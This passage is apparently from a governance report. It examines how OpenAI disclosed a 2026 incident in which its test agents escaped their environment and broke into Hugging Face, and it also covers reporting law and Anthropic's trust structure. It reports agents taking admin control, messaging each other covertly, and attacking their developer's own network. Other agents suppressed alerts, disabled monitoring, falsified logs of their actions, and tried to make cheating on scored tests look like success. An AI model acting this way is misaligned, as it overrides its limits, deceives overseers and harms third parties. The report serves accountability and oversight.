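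A statute would also need to give a safety committee equivalents of what an audit committee has: accounting standards to apply, an outside auditor it appoints, and a legal right to money for advisers. Fan and Nguyen say that the safety committee should rely on experts inside and outside the company. A law that guaranteed it a budget and staff, and let it tell regulators when management had rejected its advice, would supply most of what OpenAI's committee appears to lack. Finding members would be harder. Fan and Nguyen suggest that the National Venture Capital Association, which represents startup investors, could keep a list of candidates. But the investors have an interest in the outcome, and most people with the right expertise have worked for one of the developers or hope to.

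A company could also avoid a state's requirement by moving its incorporation to a state without one, if its board and shareholders agree. Musk's SpaceX moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in 2024. Such a move would be easiest for founders with the most votes, so a state rule would constrain them least. A federal law or a stock exchange rule would be harder to avoid, though an exchange rule could only cover companies that list their shares.

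## The Hugging Face break-in: who decided what OpenAI disclosed

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI announced this the day after it linked the break-in to its agents. It added details several times over the next four months, and it nearly always decided what to add, when, and what outsiders could check.

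### What OpenAI knew before its announcement

Most of what outsiders know about the preceding weeks comes from the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, which OpenAI published on 26 August. By its own account, OpenAI had several warnings.

- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent trading messages with other agents and using the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity test in which agents were passing messages through a shared software service. The on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop.
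- On 5 July, after the service had crashed, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took it offline and told its maker, JFrog, about the flaw the next day. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July.
- Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face's systems.
- On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face announced an intrusion, OpenAI got in touch, but only as a customer that wanted to know whether the attack had affected its data.
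- On 19 July, a new alert led OpenAI to agents that were attacking its own network. The next day staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company. OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably the intruders.

Hugging Face, the victim, therefore made the first public disclosure. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, described an attack by an autonomous AI agent. The company had also reported the attack to law enforcement without knowing whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

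Nothing in this chronology shows that anyone at OpenAI decided to hide the early warnings. The warnings seem not to have gone beyond the people who saw them, so those responsible for disclosure could not have reported them. Responders noticed the agents' messages on 27 June, yet OpenAI wrote that on 5 and 6 July the leaders in charge of incident response did not know about the messages or see why they mattered. The on-call staff may not have realised that letting the test run on 27 June also meant that nobody more senior had to consider whether to tell anyone. OpenAI has conceded that some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

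### The announcement of 21 July and the updates

OpenAI (2026) titled its announcement "OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation". It named one of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol, described the other as a more capable "pre-release model", and called its findings preliminary. The post ended with a warm quotation from Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive.

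The announcement left out the warnings of May, June and early July. It also omitted that the agents had worked together and that they had used other people's accounts on further services. OpenAI may not have known all of this two days after the alert, but its responders had investigated the events of 27 June and 5 July at the time.

OpenAI wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally, which gave the company more credit than the later chronology supports. OpenAI's own tool raised the alert of 19 July, but this was six days after the break-in at Hugging Face had ended, and the alert concerned an attack on OpenAI's network. Staff connected the two only when they compared findings with Hugging Face. California's attorney general later gave OpenAI too little credit in alleging that, by OpenAI's own account, it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face informed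 it.

OpenAI has not said who approved the text of its disclosure. It notified Hugging Face on 20 July. It also said it was regularly briefing the board's Safety and Security Committee, but the briefings it described were about the new security controls and their effects. The technical report says the people running the response reported to executive leadership and relied on outside lawyers, who were helped by experts such as the security firm CrowdStrike. Companies often hire investigators through lawyers because this can keep the findings legally privileged, but it also tends to give the lawyers a large say in what the company discloses.

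OpenAI quickly came under pressure to release more detail. Forlini's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) quoted Helen Toner, one of the directors who had dismissed Altman in 2023, asking the company to share "far more". Delangue wanted OpenAI to provide $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence and release the details for others to study, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* (2026).

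On 28 July OpenAI added seven bullet points to its post. As Fortune (2026) noted, they appeared alongside a 23-page report from Hugging Face, so the victim had published far more than the company whose agents were responsible. OpenAI disclosed that the agents had used accounts on four other services during the break-in, and "a few" more in other tests. It also said the unnamed model was a research prototype never meant for release, correcting the impression that it was on its way to customers.

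OpenAI made its next major disclosure on 5 August, in a talk at the Black Hat security conference. It revealed that agents had been sending each other messages since May and had gone on to compromise OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July. Iowa Attorney General Brenna Bird was part of a coalition of states that criticised OpenAI over the hack and its lack of transparency. Alabama Attorney General Marshall announced a subpoena on 24 August in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

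### What METR could investigate

Two reports came out on 26 August. OpenAI's was 37 pages long and the outside investigators' was 91 (Fortune, 2026). The outside investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of AI systems.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) were unusually open about the terms of their *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI set the period they could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data they saw dated from 7 July or later. They agreed with the company on seven questions about the models and their behaviour, including one added at OpenAI's request. The scope excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own network, and the quality of OpenAI's safeguards,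 its investigation and its plans to fix the problems.

This scope excluded the questions that could most damage OpenAI's managers. The investigators could explain what the agents did on 11 July, but had no mandate to ask why staff let a test continue on 27 June or why the warning was not escalated. OpenAI answered those questions itself, and was still reviewing part of its response process when it published.

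Within their scope, the investigators had a lot of access. OpenAI first planned for two days on its premises, then invited them back twice, for six days in all. They received about 1,300 unredacted transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from the system the agents had used for messages. They also spoke in some depth with nine researchers. But they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or question the main model. They had to take the company's word that the transcripts were complete, which they could test only by checks such as tracing a sample of messages back to the agents that wrote them.

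METR and Redwood took no fee, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000, because no human team could have read so much material in six days. They relied for most of the reading on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and Wijk and colleagues wrote that they could not rule out that it had misled them.

OpenAI could also redact any non-public information, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. As a safeguard, the investigators stated at the top of their report that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the text noted it. One noted redaction concerned how the main model had been trained and used. OpenAI also commented on emphasis and tone, and the investigators made some edits in response. The right to flag redactions gives the company a reason to limit them, but it is much weaker than a right to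 publish, because readers learn that something is missing without learning what it is.

The arrangement allowed outsiders with access to the transcripts to correct OpenAI's first public explanation after five weeks. On 21 July OpenAI had written that the models broke in to get the answers to their test. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents, many of which had been set impossible tasks, were mainly looking for clues about how the test was scored, so that they could make cheating pass as success. They also reported that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged messages and about 700 had joined the attack.

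### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. Tomek Korbak had been its main technical contact for METR during the investigation. He also worked on monitorability, which is how well people can catch a model misbehaving by reading the reasoning it writes out. Mikita Balesni worked on monitorability and alignment tests, and had also taken part in the investigation. Jasmine Wang helped lead the company's work on safety cases.

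On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published a letter to the Safety and Security Committee and two other internal bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they denied leaking a story about less monitorable model designs to The Information, a technology news site, and said the story had damaged their own work.

Each of them also answered a separate accusation. Korbak wrote in a post, reproduced by The Indian Express (2026), that the company gave him one reason, the way he had communicated with METR. He said it gave this reason verbally and without details, and that talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, OpenAI was still writing its policies during the investigation, and he had tried to follow them. He believes the real reason was his warnings about monitorability. Balesni said that OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety groups. According to the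 letter, he was working on an agreement between companies to keep models monitorable, and board members and top executives knew about it. The letter also says he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. According to Wang, whom Financial Express quotes, OpenAI said it was dismissing her for opening an executive's email. She replied that the company had given her access for recruiting and had not removed it when she asked, and that she opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive at once.

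OpenAI gave its first statement to the Wall Street Journal. In the statement, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the company said an investigation had confirmed that the three researchers "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It added that the misconduct went further than sharing information with an outside firm. On 9 October, OpenAI's research leaders replied to the letter, writing that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies and "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter".

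The research leaders denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns. They wrote that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for that and was very forgiving of good-faith mistakes. They described internal debate about safety as daily, often highly critical and essential to good decisions, and said they had supported the three researchers' work and their willingness to challenge ideas. They declined to give details because the company generally keeps employment matters private and did not think a public exchange would settle anything. In their letter, the researchers had asked OpenAI to bring in outside assessors as it had promised, preserve monitorability, and set out how staff may work with outside groups. OpenAI replied that it was finalising contracts with assessors and agreed that the whole industry should commit to monitorability. A research leader told staff in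 a memo that the company "strongly agreed" with the recommendations.

Outsiders cannot tell which account is right, because the two sides may not be talking about the same conduct. The researchers answered the accusations they knew of. OpenAI says there was other conduct, but has not identified the information or the policy involved, or said whether it ever told the researchers about the further accusation. It is also unclear who ran the investigation and whether anyone outside the researchers' own management reviewed the result. Knowing whether colleagues who did similar things kept their jobs would probably help most. A company can enforce a real rule selectively, in which case both accounts would be partly true.

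OpenAI may have good legal reasons for its silence, as thezvi accepts. But he points out that its agreement with the recommendations is weak evidence, since it would have expressed support whether or not it meant it. Some observers trust the company less because of an earlier case. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has said that the company fired him on a pretext after he took security concerns to the board.

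The dispute affects outside evaluators whoever is right. METR saw what OpenAI's staff chose to collect and explain, so its access depended on those employees' willingness to talk. Anyone who takes over Korbak's role now knows that the company can end someone's employment over "the way" they communicate with an evaluator. Without clear written rules, the safest course for that person is to share less. The researchers wrote to the board body that oversees safety, but the public answer came from the research leadership.

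#### David Robinson's resignation

In early October, OpenAI lost another person who worked on disclosure, David Robinson, who had led the writing of the safety reports that accompany major model releases. He announced his resignation in an essay in The Atlantic. He had worked at OpenAI for about three and a half years, helped draft the Preparedness Framework and overseen the reports for 12 frontier launches, according to NDTV Profit's *Inside OpenAI’s Latest Safety Lead Exit*.

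Robinson objected mainly to what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, in which it releases a system, finds the problems and strengthens the safeguards. He argued that this method depends on failures, which will become more serious as models improve. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes him as writing that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care. OpenAI responded that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down, and that it was working more with outside evaluators.

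Robinson's complaint matters here because, if the launch date is fixed first, the people who write the safety report can only describe the testing there was time to do. They can be completely honest and still have no influence over what the report contains. Neither Mint nor NDTV Profit mentions any claim that executives altered a safety report.

### What the law required OpenAI to report

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, was the main American law that applied to frontier developers' incidents in July. New York's similar law, the RAISE Act, is not yet in force. The European Union's AI Act also requires incident reporting, and a voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, specifies the deadlines.

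| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | AI Act and code (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force? | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | Since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| Deadline for the first report | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred | "Without undue delay"; under the code, 2 to 15 days, and 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach |
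| Who receives it | California's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| What the company judges | Whether the event meets a narrow definition | When it has "determined" that there was an incident | Whether the harm or breach was serious |

SB 53 covers four kinds of "critical safety incident", including theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) that results in death or injury. Another kind is a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. A third is harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident. The break-in at Hugging Face does not appear to have come close to any of these.

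The remaining kind of reportable incident is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring. It counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified the record of their own actions in about 7% of the transcripts. OpenAI could argue that the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, not their developer, and that small experiments did not materially raise the risk of a catastrophe. Others could reasonably disagree, but OpenAI makes the first judgement, and it could conclude in good faith that it did not have to report an incident it publicly called "unprecedented".

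The deadline also involves judgement. If OpenAI discovered the incident on 20 July, it had until 4 August to report it. If the compromise found on 5 July was already a reportable incident, the 15 days ended on 20 July, before OpenAI had told the public anything. The European code would have been stricter, since it mentions cyberattacks and allows five days from when the company learns that its model was involved. OpenAI could still have argued that it was exempt, because the AI Act does not apply to research and testing before a model goes on the market, and the prototype that did most of the damage was never going to be sold, although GPT-5.6 Sol was.

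None of these laws would have required OpenAI to tell the public. SB 53 reports are exempt from public records requests, and the state is to publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027. OpenAI's announcement of 21 July was therefore faster and more open than SB 53 required, and OpenAI alone decided what to include in it.

OpenAI had already relied on its own reading of SB 53 once in 2026. The law requires a company to follow its own published framework, but the company's employees largely determine what the framework means. In February a watchdog group accused OpenAI of releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the requirement did not apply because the model lacked long-range autonomy. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure such autonomy and had relied on indirect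 tests and "internal expert judgments", including those of its Safety Advisory Group.

#### Protection for staff

SB 53 also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, probably including all three dismissed researchers. A developer may not punish them for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the statute. If an employee sues and shows that such a report contributed to the dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. To meet that demanding standard, OpenAI would have to produce the evidence it has so far kept private.

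The statute protects employees who report to the attorney general, federal authorities, their superiors, or colleagues with authority to investigate or fix the problem. It does not list outside evaluators such as METR. Korbak's warnings to his own managers could therefore be protected while his conversations with METR were not. OpenAI says it dismissed him over the handling of information. California's general whistleblower law may help in some cases, but it too mainly covers reports to authorities and superiors.

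Large developers must also run an internal channel through which these employees can complain anonymously. The company must give the person who complained monthly updates, and must pass complaints and its responses to its officers and directors at least once a quarter. If a complaint accuses an officer or director, that person doesn't receive it. Complaints can therefore reach the board without going through line managers, although a quarterly report is slow for an attack that lasted two and a half days. The statute doesn't say who must investigate a complaint or require the directors to act on it.

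New York's RAISE Act has no comparable provisions for staff, so employees there must rely on the state's general whistleblower law. The European Union's whistleblower directive has covered reports of AI Act violations since August 2026, but it is of limited use to researchers who work in San Francisco.

### California's lawsuit and the 80 incidents

OpenAI kept disclosing problems through the autumn. In early October it reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Outside researchers found further cases in which OpenAI's agents had used websites in unintended ways. The company had also admitted that it did not monitor its agents in ways its own researchers thought important, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI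 over hacking risks* (2026).

The largest number came from Rob Bonta, California's attorney general. When he sued OpenAI on 16 November, he revealed that the company had told his office it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR noted that this exceeded what OpenAI had disclosed publicly. Bonta released a number that OpenAI had decided to give to a regulator but not to the public.

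IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that the 80 cases are ones the company reported, not confirmed cyberattacks. "Lost control" is California's description of what OpenAI told it, and may cover anything from an agent that visited a forbidden website to the attack on Hugging Face. Nobody outside OpenAI can separate the serious cases from the trivial ones without the list of cases. California alleges that OpenAI refused to give the state detailed information about all the incidents the company knew of.

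The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* also accuses OpenAI of knowingly testing dangerous models in a flawed environment, ignoring or missing signs that agents had escaped, and misleading the public about its safeguards. It alleges that the company answered subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outside parties. According to NPR, the state also accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. No court has ruled on these allegations.

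Pusateri, the company's spokesperson, replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory has found. He called the company's response since July extensive and transparent, citing the technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards and a framework for spotting agents that act against instructions. OpenAI said it had worked constructively with the attorney general's office and would continue to. Anthropic and Meta have also reported break-ins by their own models, which gives some support to the complaint about being singled out. But TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports that Bonta had said in September that his office was also examining Anthropic.

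The two claims rest on California's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, which are much older than SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law lets the state challenge misleading statements without showing that an event met SB 53's narrow definition of an incident. California is seeking court orders that change how OpenAI tests its models, the return of any profits from unlawful conduct, and penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If a court counted one violation per incident, 80 incidents would cost the two named defendants a total of $400,000. Courts can also count violations by the number of people misled, which could make the total far larger. The defendants include the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, whose oversight of the company the state had accepted as adequate a year earlier.

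California built its case partly on OpenAI's own publications, so a cautious lawyer at any developer might now advise publishing less. The state would answer that it sued because OpenAI withheld information. As long as the law leaves so much reporting to the company's judgement, its lawyers will have to weigh the risk of publishing against the risk of withholding each time. A clear duty to report every escape from a test environment would remove most of that choice.

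### How Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed theirs

Anthropic disclosed the first of Claude's four break-ins on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement, and had reported all four by 9 September. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), the company judged the behaviour misaligned and reckless but found no attempt at concealment. The verdict was frank, but Anthropic was assessing its own product. UK government testers reported a separate case.

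Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered other companies' systems during tests. CNN reported Meta's case in August, and The Indian Express reported in September that Gemini had entered the systems of three companies. Four developers therefore acknowledged the same kind of failure within about two months. It seems more likely that OpenAI's announcement prompted others to search their records, or made an admission less damaging, than that all four discovered the failure independently in that period.

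Anthropic also had the clearest case of a late report. In July Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic disclosed this on 9 October, along with other unintended actions on real websites, and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The police had marked the tip as spam, so it probably did little harm, but they called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", Fortune reported in October.

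The delay could mean that Anthropic took two months to notice, or that it noticed sooner and took time to decide whom to tell. Better monitoring would fix the first problem, but the second depends on who inside the company can contact a victim without waiting for approval. SB 53 would not have helped the police with either problem, because nobody was hurt and the law gives victims no right to hear from the developer.

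## Anthropic: a trust that elects directors and founders who hold the votes

The Anthropic employees who decide when to release a model, or when to tell the police about a false tip, work for a chief executive who answers to a board of seven directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of up to five people with no financial stake in the company, elects four. The company's seven co-founders have enough votes to choose the other three. The co-founders can probably block changes to one of the four board seats the trust fills, so neither side can be sure of a majority.

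The founders, who had all worked at OpenAI, started Anthropic in 2021 and set up the trust in 2023, a few months before OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman. Worried investors and clients then asked Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen there, and he told them it couldn't, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, also think it much less likely at Anthropic, mainly because a large enough majority of its investors can abolish the trust. That power is more reassuring for investors than for anyone who hopes the trustees would stop a dangerous model.

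### Who elects the seven directors

Anthropic priced the shares in its initial public offering at $83 on 18 November 2026, and they began trading on the Nasdaq the next day, as WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reported. The offering raised about $81 billion. A private placement with Nvidia, Microsoft, Google's parent Alphabet and others added $26 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

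Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains the five classes of share set out in the registration statement, which a company files with the US securities regulator before it sells shares to the public. Public investors hold Class A shares, with one vote each. Business partners mostly hold Class N, which has no ordinary votes, and employees other than the founders get Class E, which carries votes on only a few matters. The trust holds the single Class T share, which carries the right to elect directors. Founder LLC, a company whose members are the seven co-founders, holds the single Class F share. That share carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, and all the Class A shares together carry the other 49.9%. Neither the Class T nor the Class F share gives its holder any money.

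The Class F share protects founder control better than the ten-vote shares that many technology founders hold. Anthropic's founders own about 10% of the company, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). Ten votes on each of their shares would give them about 53% of the votes. But they have pledged to give 80% of their equity to charity, which would leave them with about 2% of the company and, with ten-vote shares, only 17% of the votes. The Class F votes don't depend on what the founders own, and new share issues can't dilute them, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*.

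Each continuing founder has one vote in Founder LLC, and a majority decides how the LLC votes the Class F share. Four founders who own less than 6% of Anthropic between them can therefore decide an ordinary shareholder vote. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, needs three other founders to agree with him to form a majority.

Founders lose their place in Founder LLC if they leave Anthropic, die, sell too many shares or are removed for cause. Once two or fewer founders "or their successors" remain, a transition begins that ends the extra votes, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. The transition lasts 90 days, according to Fortune's October account of the filing. If founders can choose their successors, they could keep control among their allies for a very long time. When the Class F share is gone, the board will split into three groups with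 three-year terms, so the remaining shareholders still won't be able to replace all of their directors at once.

The trust elects four directors, with an important exception for one seat, according to an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News. Many accounts omit this exception.

| Seats | Who fills them | Who can remove the director without cause |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | The trust alone | The trust alone |
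| 1 | The trust, if the board's nominating committee consents | The trust, if the nominating committee consents |
| 3 | Class F and Class A shareholders, with 50.1% of the votes held by Founder LLC | The same shareholders |

The founders are expected to control the nominating committee. The trust can therefore count on three seats out of seven.

### The trust wants a release stopped

Suppose that Anthropic's managers plan to release a model next week and the trustees think it too dangerous.

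1. The trustees have to learn of the plan. Fried and Reiter found that the charter in force before the listing gave the trust five days' notice of certain major transactions. A model release isn't a transaction of that kind, so the trustees depend on the company's own policies, or on someone at the company telling them.
2. They can object. The trust advises the board and management on AI risks, but it has no veto over releases like the one that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee holds.
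3. They can ask the directors to intervene. Any four of the seven can order management to hold the model back. The directors whom the trust elected don't have to do as the trustees wish.
4. If those directors refuse, the trustees can use the Class T share to replace three of them. Under Article VIII.B of the earlier charter they could apparently do so at any time and without giving a reason, unless the trust's own unpublished terms said otherwise.
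5. They still need a fourth vote. If the director in the shared seat sides with management, the trustees can't replace that person without the nominating committee's consent, and the release goes ahead.
6. If the fourth director sides with the trustees, the board can stop the release and, if necessary, dismiss Dario Amodei as chief executive. He would probably stay on the board, because the founders' votes elect him to it.

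NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the registration statement lets the trustees elect and remove directors but not dismiss the chief executive directly.

Jesse Fried, the Harvard law professor who wrote the paper with Reiter, told The New York Times that the changes made before the listing had "watered down" the trust's authority without fundamentally changing how the company is governed. The report appears in The Irish Times as *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026). He is probably right for most purposes. In a dispute over a release, though, the shared seat makes the majority, and the trustees could previously fill it alone.

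The listing may also have removed an older limit on the trust's directors. Under the earlier charter, some board decisions needed either the vote of a particular investor-elected director or the votes of at least 61% of the directors. The trust's four directors made up only 57% of the seven-member board, so they could not have made those decisions by themselves. Fried and Reiter could not see the investor agreement that listed the decisions, but such agreements usually end when a company goes public.

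Even a board with four willing directors would have to consider that Anthropic's employees, who own shares, could threaten to leave, as OpenAI's did in 2023. The company has also committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within a year, according to The Tech Portal. It made an operating loss in the third quarter. A delay of a few weeks would hardly matter against these sums, but a long halt might leave Anthropic unable to pay for the computers it has ordered.

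### The founders want a trust-elected director gone

Suppose one of the trust's directors keeps asking for more testing and the founders want to remove that director. They can't use their 50.1% of the votes to do it, because the Class F share doesn't vote on directors elected by the Class T share. This is the best protection the trust gives a dissenting director. In the earlier worked example, by contrast, a founder with 64% of the votes could replace anyone on the board.

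The earlier charter allowed the removal of any director "for cause as provided by law". If the current charter still does, the founders might use their votes to remove a director on that ground. But in Delaware, cause generally means serious misconduct or neglect. Disagreeing with the chief executive about safety is neither, and a director removed for it could contest the removal in court.

The earlier charter also kept the founders from enlarging the board to outnumber the director. The company needed the trust's consent to change the number of directors, unless the trust elected at least half of any new ones. If the company added two seats without that consent, for example, the trust would elect at least five of the nine directors.

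The founders can't start the removal of the director who holds the shared seat, because the nominating committee can only consent or refuse. They have more influence when the seat is empty, because the committee can turn down one nominee after another. While the seat stayed empty, the board would have three directors chosen by the trust and three by the founders' votes. A tied board can't order management to do anything new, so if management already has the authority to release a model, a tie favours the founders.

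A board of six is a realistic prospect. Jay Kreps, one of the trust's directors, stepped down in May 2026. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, noted in an online discussion that this left three trust-elected directors out of six, five weeks after Anthropic had announced that trust-elected directors were a majority.

### Shareholders want the trust abolished

Investors who decide that the trust costs them too much may be able to change it without the trustees' consent. When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it called the arrangement an experiment and described "failsafe" provisions that let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust and its powers. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, 2023), written by legal advisers to the trust who helped draft the design, explains that the required supermajority rises over time because the company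 should need fewer corrections as it gains experience, and because the stakes will grow.

Critics soon noticed that outsiders could not tell how strong this made the trust. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that the unpublished terms might leave the trustees with no real power. The threshold has since been reported as 85%, although Fried and Reiter still described it as undisclosed in May 2026.

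Whether shareholders could reach the 85% needed to abolish the trust depends on which votes count. If the Class F share counts, the founders can block abolition alone, since everyone else has 49.9%. If only ordinary shares count, the founders have 10%, and more than 94% of the remaining shares would have to vote for abolition. Amazon or Google could then block it by joining the founders, provided that their shares counted, because each has a stake worth more than $100 billion. It would therefore be close to impossible for shareholders to abolish the trust against the founders' wishes.

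The trust therefore depends heavily on the people it is supposed to restrain. If the founders turned against it, they would need the support of nearly all the large investors, who are also the most likely to agree with them after a costly delay. The other shareholders would gain less than they might expect from helping, because without the Class T share, its four seats would presumably go to a general vote, where the founders have 50.1%. The directors would still have to follow the public benefit provisions in the charter, according to Reuters' account of the filing, carried by KSL.

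Fried and Reiter see the failsafe as a sensible precaution against trustees who do too much. Their example is the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's, whose independent directors could overrule its owner, Unilever, to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors announced, over Unilever's objections, that the brand would not renew the licence under which an Israeli firm sold its ice cream. Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value in the fight that followed. In 2022 it gave the firm what it needed to keep selling permanently in Israel and the territories Israel controls, which was the opposite of what the directors wanted.

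The ice-cream case shows that a guardian can misjudge its power, but it is weak evidence of how often trustees at an AI company would act rashly. Fried and Reiter concede that the failsafe also makes the trustees more likely to do too little. They expect investors to leave the trust alone if humanity is really at risk, partly because investors would fear public criticism. That is optimistic, because in a real dispute the investors and trustees would probably disagree about the size of the risk.

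Hardly anyone else can make the trustees do their job. Groups of stockholders that have held enough stock for long enough can sue to enforce the trust. Because the trust isn't a charity, no state attorney general supervises it the way California's and Delaware's supervise OpenAI's Foundation.

### The trustees

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Since then the trustees have elected their own successors, in consultation with the company. Their terms last one year, which is short for people who may have to resist a powerful management, though the other trustees decide whether to renew them.

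Trustees can't own Anthropic stock. Fried and Reiter understand that the company gives the trust a modest amount of money for expenses. If the trust has no other money, the trustees can't hire many people to examine a model and have to rely on what Anthropic's staff tell them.

After the physicist Christopher Stubbs joined on 21 October 2026, four of the trust's five seats were filled. UA.News' *Astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs joins Anthropic trust* lists the other trustees as Neil "Buddy" Shah, the trust's chair and head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, head of the Center for a New American Security; and Ben Bernanke, former chair of the Federal Reserve. Stubbs has written about how hard it is to reproduce research done with AI, since models may answer the same question differently each time.

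None of the four made their career in AI safety. The first trustees included Paul Christiano, who now sits on the board of OpenAI's Foundation. Kingston, writing before Stubbs joined, thought the trust was well equipped to judge foreign policy and economic disruption but less equipped to judge the danger of losing control of AI, although Bernanke had endorsed a book about that danger. Trustees who can't tell a good test from a bad one will find it difficult to contradict executives who can, though they don't need to be able to run the tests themselves.

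The prospect of a senior job at Anthropic could also affect a trustee's independence. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, became a trustee in January 2026 and left later that year to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Nothing suggests that he lacked independence while he served. But the rule against owning stock, which is meant to keep trustees from gaining by the company's success, does little about the prospect of a job there. A ban on joining the company for a few years after leaving the trust would address this.

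The trust was also slow to use its main power, the right to elect a majority of the board. It was to get that right in May 2027 or when Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. Anthropic raised that much years before 2027, but trust-elected directors became a majority only in April 2026, when the company announced the appointment of Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis. By Fried and Reiter's count, one of the four trust-elected directors was Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, a co-founder and the chief executive's sister. She has since moved to one of the seats that shareholders elect.

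The trustees may have more influence through advice than through elections. They reportedly had some say in Anthropic's decision to give only selected users access to Claude Mythos Preview because the model was so capable at cybersecurity. The prospectus cites this limited release as an example of the company's restraint. If the trustees did influence the decision, they did so by persuading managers who were free to ignore them. Those managers may have needed little persuading if they already wanted to be careful.

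### The committees and the scaling-policy officer

The board has a safety and risk committee. In October 2026 its members were Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to KSL. Narasimhan has overseen the regulatory approval of more than 35 medicines, but neither he nor Liddell is an AI specialist. KSL mentions no power for the committee to halt a release. The committee is the obvious candidate for the independent board committee that the White House Accord calls for.

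Anthropic's audit and pay committees consist entirely of independent directors, but its nominating committee includes Daniela Amodei, a founder. Anthropic put her on it using Nasdaq's exemption for controlled companies, which applies because the trust can elect most of the board. The trust's power has therefore allowed a founder to join the committee that can refuse the trust's choice for the seventh seat.

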